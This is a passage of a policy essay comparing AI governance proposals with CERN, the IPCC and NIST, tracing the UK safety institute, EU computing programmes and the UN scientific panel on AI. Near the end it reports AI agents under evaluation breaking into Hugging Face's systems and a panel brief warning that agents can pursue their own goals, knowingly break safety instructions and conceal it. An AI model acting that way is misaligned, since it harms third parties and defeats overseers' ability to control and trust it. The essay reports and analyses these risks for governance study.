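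Other papers took up the idea of an international developer. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that only one international body be allowed to build advanced AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a milder scheme, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", that could spread the benefits of AI. The paper presents the safety benefits as less certain, because the Collaborative would have to build systems powerful enough to improve international stability without helping dangerous ones to spread, and it is unclear whether anyone could do both.

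### A joint safety laboratory

The same paper proposes an "AI Safety Project", which would research safety without trying to build the most powerful systems. It would have a lot of computing power and engineering staff, and would recruit leading experts to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. The proposal is based on CERN and the fusion project ITER, but the Project need not be an intergovernmental body, because much of the expertise is in companies and charities. It would get access to AI models through agreements with the leading developers.

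That last condition is a large departure from CERN, which owns the machines its scientists need. A safety laboratory without frontier models of its own would need companies' consent to study theirs, as the British institute does.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) supports such a collaboration but names two dangers. Sharing safety research could spread knowledge that also has harmful uses, and companies might do less safety work of their own if governments were doing it. The paper recommends restricting membership, securing information, and giving company researchers joint appointments or advisory roles. Joint appointments might well keep companies involved, but they would also put people under scrutiny on the laboratory's staff.

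Past cooperation on nuclear safety gives some reason to expect trouble over sharing AI safety research. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies took close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Much AI safety research is similarly complex. For example, a researcher who explains how to stop a model from deceiving people may have to explain how the model works.

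The British proposal of June 2023, which officials described in briefings before Sunak's trip to Washington, did not specify the kind of laboratory. The Wilson Center described an international AI research body under CERN's own auspices. According to Information Age, former chancellor Sajid Javid told reporters that the CERN model would provide a "very controlled environment" and that the world needed "ethical research backed by western governments" as well as a regulator. A controlled environment sounds more like Hogarth's Island than CERN, which hosts thousands of visiting scientists and publishes its results.

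In the same month, the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, recommended a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI, and hoped it would later serve an international regulator too. Sentinel was closer to what Britain later built because it could start with one country.

### What Britain kept

Sunak did not mention CERN when he announced the institute in October 2023. Britain paid for it alone instead of sharing the cost with other countries, as CERN's members do. It could afford to because testing a model costs far less than training one. The argument for sharing the cost of a huge machine therefore applies much less strongly to examining frontier AI than to building it.

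The institute only partly follows CERN's practice of sharing results. Sunak promised to make its work "available to the world". He called this morally right and in keeping with Britain's historic role, and added that leading on safe AI would attract jobs and investment. But a treaty binds CERN's members to share its results, whereas Sunak made his promise in a speech, and ministers can withdraw it. The institute also has to protect companies' secrets and any information that would help someone make weapons. It releases its testing software for free, but its 2025 trends report presents aggregated results, which outsiders can't fully check.

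CERN's two detector teams could each check the other's discovery, and safety institutes could usefully copy this part of its design. If several institutes tested the same model separately, agreement between them would be good evidence that the tests were sound. Hogarth's plan for a network of institutes might reduce this kind of checking, because it would divide the work to save companies' time.

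The institute took up one complaint from Hogarth's essay. He had objected that only private companies could study the "unconstrained base models" (models not yet trained to refuse harmful requests), with no oversight from governments or academics. The access agreements of 2023 were a first step towards changing that. Britain also adopted a version of the public-computing idea, as a separate national programme. In the October speech, Sunak promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and said researchers and businesses would be able to use the country's growing computing power.

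### Europe's version

In the European Union, "a CERN for AI" became mainly an argument about computing power and economic independence. Belfield cites a Euractiv report from July 2024 that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had signaled support for a €100 billion proposal under that name. Reddel and Pataki write in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that she assigned members of her new team to carry out the idea that autumn. Reddel and Pataki complained that earlier proposals had focused too narrowly on the use of AI in science and universities.

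At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen described a larger project, a new €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" (very large data centres for training AI), as a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris action summit*). Datacenter Forum's *EU launches InvestAI to mobilise 200 billion investment in AI* gives a fuller account, in which she said the partnership would let all Europe's scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", develop the most advanced models.

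The gigafactories only slightly resemble CERN, whose members own their laboratory and sell nothing from it. The European Commission describes the gigafactories as "private-led", with access for researchers, industry and public bodies. It hopes that steady demand from the gigafactories will also help Europe design and eventually make its own AI processors. A government that helps a company build a data centre, and gets some computing time for scientists in return, is subsidising an industry.

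The European motive for a shared AI laboratory has more in common with CERN's origins than the safety proposals do. Europeans in the early 1950s also feared falling behind the United States and losing their best scientists to it. CERN's history does not provide a reason to build a laboratory to prevent a catastrophe.

### Where AI differs from particle physics

CERN's members built a collider that nobody else had or wanted to sell, whereas AI companies already own the largest machines for training AI and employ many of the leading researchers. The scale of private spending makes this hard to change. *Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, noted that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. EU rules capped the computing budget of one "AI factory", an earlier and smaller kind of public computing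 centre, at €400 million. That was enough to buy about 5,000 of the best chips, while OpenAI was building clusters with more than 100,000.

AI hardware also becomes outdated much faster than physics equipment. CERN has used the collider's tunnel since the 1980s, and physicists can spend a career on one machine. The best AI chips fall behind within a few years, so countries that pooled their money to buy them would soon have to do so again. CERN's council could wait fourteen years between approving the collider and seeing the first proton beam because it had no commercial competitors.

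An AI safety laboratory would also find it harder than CERN does to publish its results. CERN can publish everything because its measurements of particles such as the Higgs boson are of no use to criminals. Safety researchers may discover a reliable way around a model's safeguards, or find that a model can help with a biological weapon, and publishing the details could cause the harm they are trying to prevent. Withholding some results is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that a shared laboratory would serve everyone.

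Cooperation between CERN's members was easier because they had no commercial product, so none of them gave up a market by sharing. The main exception is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN in 1989 and which the laboratory released for anyone to use free of charge in 1993. The web benefited people around the world, but the largest fortunes from it went to American companies. The Centre for Future Generations complains that the EU largely failed to profit from the internet revolution and could miss out on AI as well. CERN's openness is an awkward model for addressing that concern, since the laboratory gave away the invention that did most to spread the internet.

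### The blueprint's answers

*Building CERN for AI* is the most detailed reply to these objections. It proposes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI, costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is roughly eight times CERN's budget a year, but the total is less than half of what Microsoft alone planned to spend in 2025.

The Centre for Future Generations answers that the player with the most money will not necessarily win. It points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just had a striking success with relatively few resources. Progress was increasingly coming from further training after a model's initial training, and from giving models more computation while they answer. The think tank hoped this would give newcomers an opening, especially in research on reliability. The argument was reasonable in January 2025, but the richest companies could use the new methods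 too. In July 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reported that Mistral, the French AI company, still had not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek.

Under the blueprint, the laboratory would run research programmes with different security requirements side by side and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The first members would be the EU and its close neighbours, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. As others joined, different tiers of membership would protect sensitive technology. These precautions are sensible for a laboratory that, under the plan, should be able to build the most advanced systems in the world, but they would also make it much less open than CERN.

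To attract staff, the institution would offer competitive pay and look for internationally famous leaders. It would work closely with companies from the start and earn some of its income by licensing technology and renting out computing power. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives. Two boards of independent experts would advise them, one checking whether the work followed the mission and the other handling scaling and deployment.

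Despite its name, the plan takes much of its structure from ARPA, the American agency founded after Sputnik. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, and in-house teams would do the work that needed secrecy or close collaboration. The think tank proposes setting up the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a form of research partnership that EU law already provides for, so it would not need its own treaty. The plan mainly keeps CERN's pooled money and ambition, so CERN's success is little evidence that the rest of the plan would work.

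### What governments had funded by December 2026

No government had paid for anything like the Island. European governments and the Commission had launched three programmes with some claim to the CERN idea:

| Programme | Launch | Money | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | Fund announced February 2025, bidding opened July 2026 | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Up to seven industry-led data centres |
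| RAISE | November 2025 | €107 million for a pilot | A network of existing research teams, data and computing |
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | December 2026 | Over €1 billion at the start | A non-profit research laboratory |

Most of the planned funding for the gigafactories has not been committed. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) gives the €10 billion as the maximum for EU and national funding combined. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. Each site is to have at least 100,000 advanced chips, which McNeil reports would make it about four times as powerful as the data centres then running in the EU. But OpenAI was already building clusters of about that size in early 2025.

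RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is much smaller and more academic. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes a network with no single physical centre that will apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate modelling. The EU's research programme is to spend a further €600 million to give scientists access to the gigafactories, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches RAISE to promote use of artificial intelligence in science*. In a submission on the plan, the Centre for Future Generations argued that the slow adoption of AI in science reflected a deeper problem. Europe lacked trustworthy AI of its own, it said, and the larger institution it proposed would address this.

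EFAI, a planned European AI research laboratory, looks most like CERN. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement of 2 December, names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the founders, with the European Commission. They will pool public computing capacity and private investment in the laboratory. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027 and is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

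The private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). That is €160 million a year, just over a tenth of CERN's budget. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article written by AI agents, puts the public contribution at 100 million hours of chip time a year. If that figure is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly a ninth of the chips in one planned gigafactory. The laboratory is to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, which may be a better use of a modest budget than trying to outspend the leading companies.

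None of the three programmes has AI safety as its main purpose, so the joint safety laboratory remained a proposal. CERN itself turned to a company, Mistral, for help with AI. Constantin (2026), in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*, reports that the two signed a statement of intent in October to build a model trained on billions of simulated collisions. They did not disclose a budget.

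## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for its member governments. Governments used it as a model for an international report on the risks of advanced AI, first published in May 2024, and later for a United Nations panel. By contrast, they did little with the nuclear comparison, and Europe used the CERN comparison mostly for industrial policy.

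In his October 2023 speech, Sunak justified the British testing institute by arguing that companies should not be the only ones testing their products. He mentioned the IPCC later, when discussing the lack of a shared international understanding of the risks, and did not present it as a precedent for the institute. The institute supplies the AI report's secretariat, but its testing has no counterpart at the IPCC, which has no laboratories.

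### The panel of 2018

Canada and France had tried to copy the IPCC five years earlier. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (June 2018), Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron called for an "international study group" on AI. According to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, they announced plans that December for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the IPCC.

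The mandate published by the Government of Canada gave the panel a very broad range of possible topics, from data privacy to the future of work. Scientists, companies, civil society groups and governments would take part, and they would write reports when members asked for them. The panel's mission was to guide "the responsible adoption of AI", so its founders were thinking more about using AI well than about preventing a disaster.

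Just over a year later the panel had a new name, the Global Partnership on AI, and the United States was the only G7 country that had not agreed to join. It agreed before the launch in June 2020. The partnership sponsored research on many AI topics but never became the "global point of reference" its founders had wanted. In July 2024 it merged its work with that of the OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, in a partnership of 44 countries.

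The fullest study of the climate comparison is *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It attributes the urgency for a new effort to the release of ChatGPT. The IPCC precedent had led to a loose research partnership after 2018, but it led to a published report within seven months of the Bletchley Park summit, so alarm about the technology probably did more than the precedent to move governments.

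### Climate conferences and a climate panel

Sunak's first climate comparison was with the COPs (Conferences of the Parties), the annual climate negotiations among the nearly 200 parties to the 1992 UN climate convention. In June 2023, he said Britain would host a summit on AI safety "just as we unite through COP to tackle climate change". About 30 governments attended the summit at Bletchley Park, which had no treaty and included companies alongside ministers.

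The summit did become a series, as Sunak hoped, with later meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. But a treaty fixes much of a COP's agenda, whereas each host of an AI summit could choose its own. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment. The order of events also differed. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, governments signed the climate convention two years later, and the first COP met in 1995. Britain launched the AI summits and the scientific report in the same week.

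On 13 September 2023, von der Leyen praised the IPCC for giving policymakers the latest science and told the European Parliament, "I believe we need a similar body for AI" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She wanted it to cover benefits as well as risks, involve technology companies, and allow a "fast" international response. The IPCC, by contrast, has only governments as members and is not known for speed.

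Six weeks later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a more detailed plan. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and then ran another AI company, and his co-authors included Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their panel would regularly evaluate AI's capabilities, direction and risks. It would cover only safety and security and have no power to regulate.

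The proposed AI panel would produce expert assessments like the IPCC's but with as little politics as possible, although governments run the IPCC and approve its conclusions. The panel would also do work that the IPCC does not, such as estimating when AI would reach particular milestones and helping to develop measures of progress where none existed. Companies would share information "at a high level of detail" in return for protection of their intellectual property. This would have solved the real problem of getting information from companies, but two of the proposal's seven authors ran companies that the panel would have assessed. The plan left direct research to a separate network of safety institutes.

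Sunak announced his version on 26 October, the day before Suleyman and his co-authors published theirs. Sunak said that without a shared understanding of the risks, countries "cannot hope to work together to address them". He proposed a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, which would publish a report on the state of AI science.

By the end of the summit a week later, the experts nominated by countries were no longer going to write the report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) gave the writing to a group of leading academics under Yoshua Bengio and made the nominees his advisers. Sunak still described the idea as "inspired by the way" the IPCC "was set up", but this change made the report quite unlike one by the IPCC.

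### How the climate panel works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* (Pouget, 2024) traces it to meetings in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, where scientists discussed the warming climate and people's apparent role in it. Governments set up an intergovernmental panel rather than rely on independent groups like these, partly because American officials did not want scientists pressing for a treaty without governments having a say.

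The IPCC assesses published work, most of it peer-reviewed, and does no research of its own. Its authors are divided into three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. The panel's 195 member governments first agree on an outline for each report. Governments and observer organisations then nominate scientists, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses the authors based on expertise and a balance of regions and disciplines.

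The authors then write a first draft for other experts to review and a second for both experts and governments, and they have to consider every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and addressed about 78,000 comments.

Finally, government delegates meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and a sentence goes in only if no government maintains an objection. The authors attend and can refuse any change that contradicts the underlying chapters, so delegates can soften or remove a finding but can't easily invent one. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a statement that people were affecting the climate. After long argument, the delegates agreed that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence". The process is slow, but governments find it hard to dismiss conclusions they have approved.

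IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. They express confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they use words with set meanings: "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Readers can therefore follow a single question from one report to the next, such as whether people are the main cause of recent warming:

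| Report | Finding on the human role | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Too early to detect with certainty | none given |
| 1995 | "Discernible" influence | none given |
| 2001 | "Likely" the main cause | over 66% |
| 2007 | "Very likely" the main cause | over 90% |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" the main cause | over 95% |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that people have warmed the climate | stated as fact |

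*Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), which draws lessons for a panel on drug-resistant infections, reports that the IPCC has completed six rounds of assessment, each lasting five to eight years, and is now in its seventh. The first round also considered how governments should respond to climate change. The UN then gave that question to a separate negotiating committee, which drafted the 1992 climate convention, and left the IPCC to provide scientific and technical advice.

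### What scientists knew in 1988

When governments founded the IPCC, scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii for thirty years, and its concentration had risen from about 315 parts per million to about 350. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that the gas traps heat. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C.

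When the IPCC published its first report, scientists could not yet show that people had already changed the climate. The report found that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over a century, but said this was still within the range of natural variation. It said unequivocal proof of human influence would probably take a decade or more.

The IPCC is a better precedent than most for acting before a disaster, because its founders acted without having seen a climate disaster comparable to Hiroshima. They could measure the cause, though, and they had a theory connecting it with the harm and a rough estimate of the harm's size. In 2023 AI researchers could measure computing power, but they had no comparable theory connecting it with harm.

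### A report with one editor

The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, a press release of February 2024, describes the report's principles as "inspired by best practice" at bodies such as the IPCC. The principles themselves, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), set up a very different process:

| Feature | IPCC | AI report |
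|---|---|---|
| Who decides the final wording | Governments approve the summary with the authors | The chair |
| Who chooses the authors | An elected bureau, from nominations | The chair |
| What governments do | Agree the outline, review drafts, approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| What happens to disagreements | Delegates negotiate until nobody objects | The chair decides, and advisers may publish a dissent |
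| Sources | Mostly peer-reviewed | Any "high-quality" source |
| Policy | Authors assess options but do not recommend any | No recommendations |
| Schedule | Every five to eight years | Two versions planned for 2024, later about one a year |

Giving one person the final say saves the most time. Bengio could settle in an afternoon an argument that might have kept IPCC delegates up all night. But it also makes the report's authority depend heavily on his own. He is among the most respected researchers in the field, but he had publicly warned about catastrophic risks from AI before he took the job, and a reader who thinks those warnings exaggerated has some reason to distrust his editing. To correct for this, the principles require the report to set out where experts disagree and why. About 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition.

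The advisers came from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, with the OECD joining later, so the report had comments from both China and the United States. Bengio said in the UK government's press release that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but the rules allowed their nominees only to advise. The Irish adviser found the tone of the interim version "excessively negative", and that version was published with his objection in it. At the IPCC, a government with the same complaint could have held up the summary until the authors changed it.

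That saved time, but it also meant that no government had agreed to the findings. The interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the views of the supporting governments, the contributors or even the chair. Ministers could therefore ignore findings they disliked without going back on anything their governments had approved.

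Avoiding policy recommendations reduces legitimacy less than the other choices do, and the IPCC avoids them too. It lets countries that disagree about regulation support the same report. Avoiding recommendations is difficult, though. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a notice about the 2026 edition from the Canadian-based think tank IISD, states that the report "recommends" that developers combine several methods of managing risk. Such advice is still very different from telling a government to pass a law.

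The looser rule on sources lets the writers use new research, much of which AI researchers post online without peer review. It also means they must decide which company papers to trust, whereas the IPCC relies partly on journals for that.

All this made the process fast. The interim version came out six and a half months after the summit and the full edition in January 2025, only slightly behind schedule. The IPCC also worked quickly at first, finishing its first assessment in under two years, when it had fewer members and governments had less at stake in the wording.

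Pouget and colleagues call the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks, but they object that Britain wrote the procedures alone. Most of the countries involved were rich, and the report left out both the benefits of AI and systems such as facial recognition that were already affecting people's lives. In its *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until the report had a suitable international home. The secretariat was still in the British institute for the 2026 edition.

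### Evidence without a thermometer

Climate scientists mostly work from public data gathered by weather stations, ships and satellites. Much of the best evidence about frontier AI, including unpublished test results and records of how people use the products, belongs to the companies that build it. The AI report had no way to use confidential data, so it assessed a literature from which companies had withheld some of the most important facts.

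The IPCC depends on thousands of outside scientists to produce the studies it reviews, but independent research on frontier models was scarce in 2023. A safety institute can help fill this gap by testing models itself and publishing the results for review in the report. Pouget and colleagues suggest that institutes could also act as trusted intermediaries, receiving data from companies and removing commercial secrets before publication. The need for this evidence is probably the best argument for an institute that climate history provides, though Sunak did not make it.

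Sunak mentioned only the IPCC in his two speeches, but he could also have cited a closer British precedent, the Hadley Centre. Margaret Thatcher opened this climate research unit at the national weather service in 1990. Its scientists built climate models, and it housed the support staff for the IPCC's working group on physical science. Like the planned AI institute, it was a government research body that also served an international assessment.

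AI researchers also lack an equivalent of global temperature, a single figure that most experts accept as a measure of the problem. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) mentions a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that lists some 1,600 AI risks, but an average of fraud, job losses and bioweapons would be meaningless. Test scores are more useful, but they can't be compared over long periods as thermometer readings since 1850 can. Models improved rapidly on the British institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks between 2023 and 2025, and once they can do all of them, the testers will need harder tasks and will have to start a new series.

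Findings about AI can also go out of date before publication. The first full edition of Bengio's report covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of reasoning, and Bengio added a note about the results before the report came out in January. In October 2025 he began issuing shorter "key updates" between editions. The problem would be much worse on the IPCC's schedule. A six-year report begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would appear in late 2028.

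Disagreement among experts is harder to fix with a better timetable. In 1990, climate scientists disagreed about how much the planet would warm and how soon they could detect human influence on it, and they could narrow the range as measurements came in. AI experts disagree about whether some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of AI altogether, are realistic. Sunak wanted to follow the IPCC in reaching "an international scientific consensus", but his government's rules for the report were more realistic and asked the authors to describe disagreements as well as agreement. That may be all an honest AI report can do at present. It gives ministers something they can use, but it won't put much pressure on governments to act.

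### Whether one report is enough

Defenders of the comparison say countries need to agree on the facts before they can agree on what to do. The Global Observatory calls technical consensus a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment to protect people from AI, and it cites the IPCC as proof that the UN can build such a consensus. Pouget and colleagues also think progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation has required a shared scientific understanding.

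Governments do not always need scientific consensus before they act. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer. Consensus may also achieve little. The IPCC's reports informed the 1992 climate convention and later treaties, yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2023 than in 1990. Emissions might have risen further without the IPCC.

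Pouget and colleagues ask whether any single body could do the job. They think the demands on it conflict. Including every country gives a report political weight but slows it down and brings in topics that some countries care about more than safety. Involving officials in the drafting makes their governments more likely to accept the report, but also more likely to weaken it. Critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic about the effects of climate change for the sake of political compromise.

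The study therefore proposes two reports. The UN would produce one every few years on a broad range of AI issues, with governments closely involved, much as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI, to inform the UN's work. The OECD, the network of safety institutes or the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, could host this second report. The study acknowledges that later attempts to imitate the IPCC have not had the same influence and that the IPCC itself has become more politicised.

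Pouget and colleagues also consider two bodies similar to the IPCC. The UN-linked biodiversity panel lets governments approve its summaries with less detailed scrutiny and accepts a wider range of sources, including indigenous knowledge. The UN's committee on atomic radiation lets governments review drafts but not approve them. Pouget and colleagues think this arrangement works because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economics, but they doubt it would suit AI.

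Another possible compromise is to let governments vote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could change a report's wording by a two-thirds majority, so that one or two objectors could not delay the report. Outvoted governments would have less reason to accept the result.

The Carnegie study cites the Stern Review of 2006 as proof that an outside report can influence the UN without any formal link. The British government commissioned the economist Nicholas Stern to review the economics of climate change, and he finished in little more than a year. His review is arguably a closer precedent for Bengio's report than the IPCC is, because one expert led it, one government paid for it, and other countries took notice of it for its quality. But Stern could rely on nearly two decades of IPCC assessments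 for his science.

### The UN's own panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, no more than two of any nationality, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The UN has no power to review or approve their findings.

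The consensus had ended by the time the Assembly voted on the panel's members. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Russia, China and America's European allies in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The previous month, President Trump had also ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC. The panel can assess American research without American support, but most of the leading developers are American, and they have less reason to help a body their government opposes.

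In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described how governments argued over the panel's design. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel worked and more influence over nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any such role, and the final resolution was vague. Governments set the procedures of the IPCC and the biodiversity panel through a plenary, a meeting of all member governments, but the resolution did not specify how the AI panel would get its rules.

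Oweke writes that nearly everyone wanted to protect the UN Scientific Panel on AI from technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly at big American ones. Excluding such people would have deprived the panel of knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. In July, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that the panel had still not shown what its independence meant or how it would secure it.

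The UN chose something close to the option that Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They had warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute attention to AI risks without winning the support that comes from involving governments. The panel resembles the radiation committee more than the IPCC, and it overlaps with Bengio's existing report. At their first meeting, in March 2026, the members elected Bengio co-chair, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa. His role in both efforts should help them avoid contradicting each other by accident, but it also makes any agreement between them less than fully independent confirmation.

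The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after that meeting, and promised a comprehensive one in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to agriculture, human rights and child safety. According to the United Nations' summary, the main difficulty for policymakers is that good rules for AI depend on evidence, but a government that waits for conclusive evidence may miss its chance to prevent harm. Climate scientists could have described the same difficulty in 1990. Governments were due to discuss the findings in Geneva the following week. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls the Geneva meeting the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members.

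An incident that summer showed how quickly such a panel could respond. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the breach, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

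The IPCC has no procedure for assessing an event within a few months. The AI panel did so by releasing an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that the panel's briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. That was a sensible choice while governments were deciding how to respond, though the panel will have to correct any mistakes in public.

Its next brief, in November, covered what countries need to benefit from AI. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that their safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little digital text. The panel suggested that countries could use tests written with native speakers to find out how well AI systems work for their own people.

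## The national standards laboratory and the US institute

American officials rarely used historical comparisons to make the case for their institute. They put it inside NIST, the federal measurement agency, and justified it mainly by citing that agency's own record.

The AI company Anthropic had made the argument first, in *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (April 2023). It urged Congress to give NIST's AI programmes $15 million more, writing that NIST had over a century of experience in building "measurement infrastructure" and was therefore "the natural place" to work out how to measure AI.

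### An argument from NIST's record

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, promising to build on "NIST's long history of producing scientifically grounded definitions, metrics, and frameworks" (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*; Raimondo, 2023). Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser and a former head of NIST, also cited the agency's "strong track record" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director. In May 2024, NIST director Laurie Locascio told a House committee that the agency had "enabled trusted weights and measures for almost 125 years" (*Examining NIST’s Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*).

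Kelly's best opportunity to name a precedent came at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and transcribed in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Gregory Allen asked whether she had one in mind for the planned international network of institutes. He mentioned the nuclear agency, which he thought a poor fit, and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Kelly replied that she had talked to people who ran such bodies, though she didn't say which, and had concluded that the network should be decentralised and nimble. She then offered aircraft safety rules as an example of American leadership, but said her institute issued guidance, not requirements. She returned to NIST, citing its Nobel Prizes and "120-year history", to explain why one body should do research, testing and guidance together. She also called the institute a "nimble startup", much as Hogarth had described the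 British taskforce.

Raimondo did use history for purposes other than justifying a testing institute. At Bletchley Park, she argued for global coordination on AI by recalling that rival superpowers had cooperated in the nuclear age. A year later, at the network's inaugural convening, she cited the damage done by brittle supply chains as a warning against pursuing speed and profit alone (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*).

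NIST also made no historical argument when Congress asked about money. The chairman of the House science committee asked why the institute needed $50 million. In its written answers, NIST (2024) said that foreign governments and private companies were investing billions in AI, and that the American government needed its own experts and tools. About $40 million of the request was for the institute itself. Locascio also testified that roof leaks at NIST had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars and that about 63% of its research facilities fell below federal standards.

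Advocates continued to cite NIST's record after the Biden administration ended. A coalition letter of May 2025, Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025), said NIST had been a "trusted and impartial leader" for more than a century. Another, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), made the same case for the renamed institute. The institute's allocation was then $10 million, the same as in 2024 and a quarter of what NIST had requested.

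An agency's own record can be better evidence than an analogy to another agency, because nobody has to show that the two agencies are alike. But the record is only relevant if the new task resembles the agency's earlier ones.

### What a standards laboratory does

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. At the time, American cities and trades used conflicting measures, and manufacturers sent electrical instruments to Europe for calibration because no American laboratory could calibrate them. Germany and Britain already had national laboratories. No disaster prompted NIST's founding, so it would have been a good precedent for creating an institute before any catastrophe, but Raimondo, Kelly and Locascio did not use it that way in these speeches.

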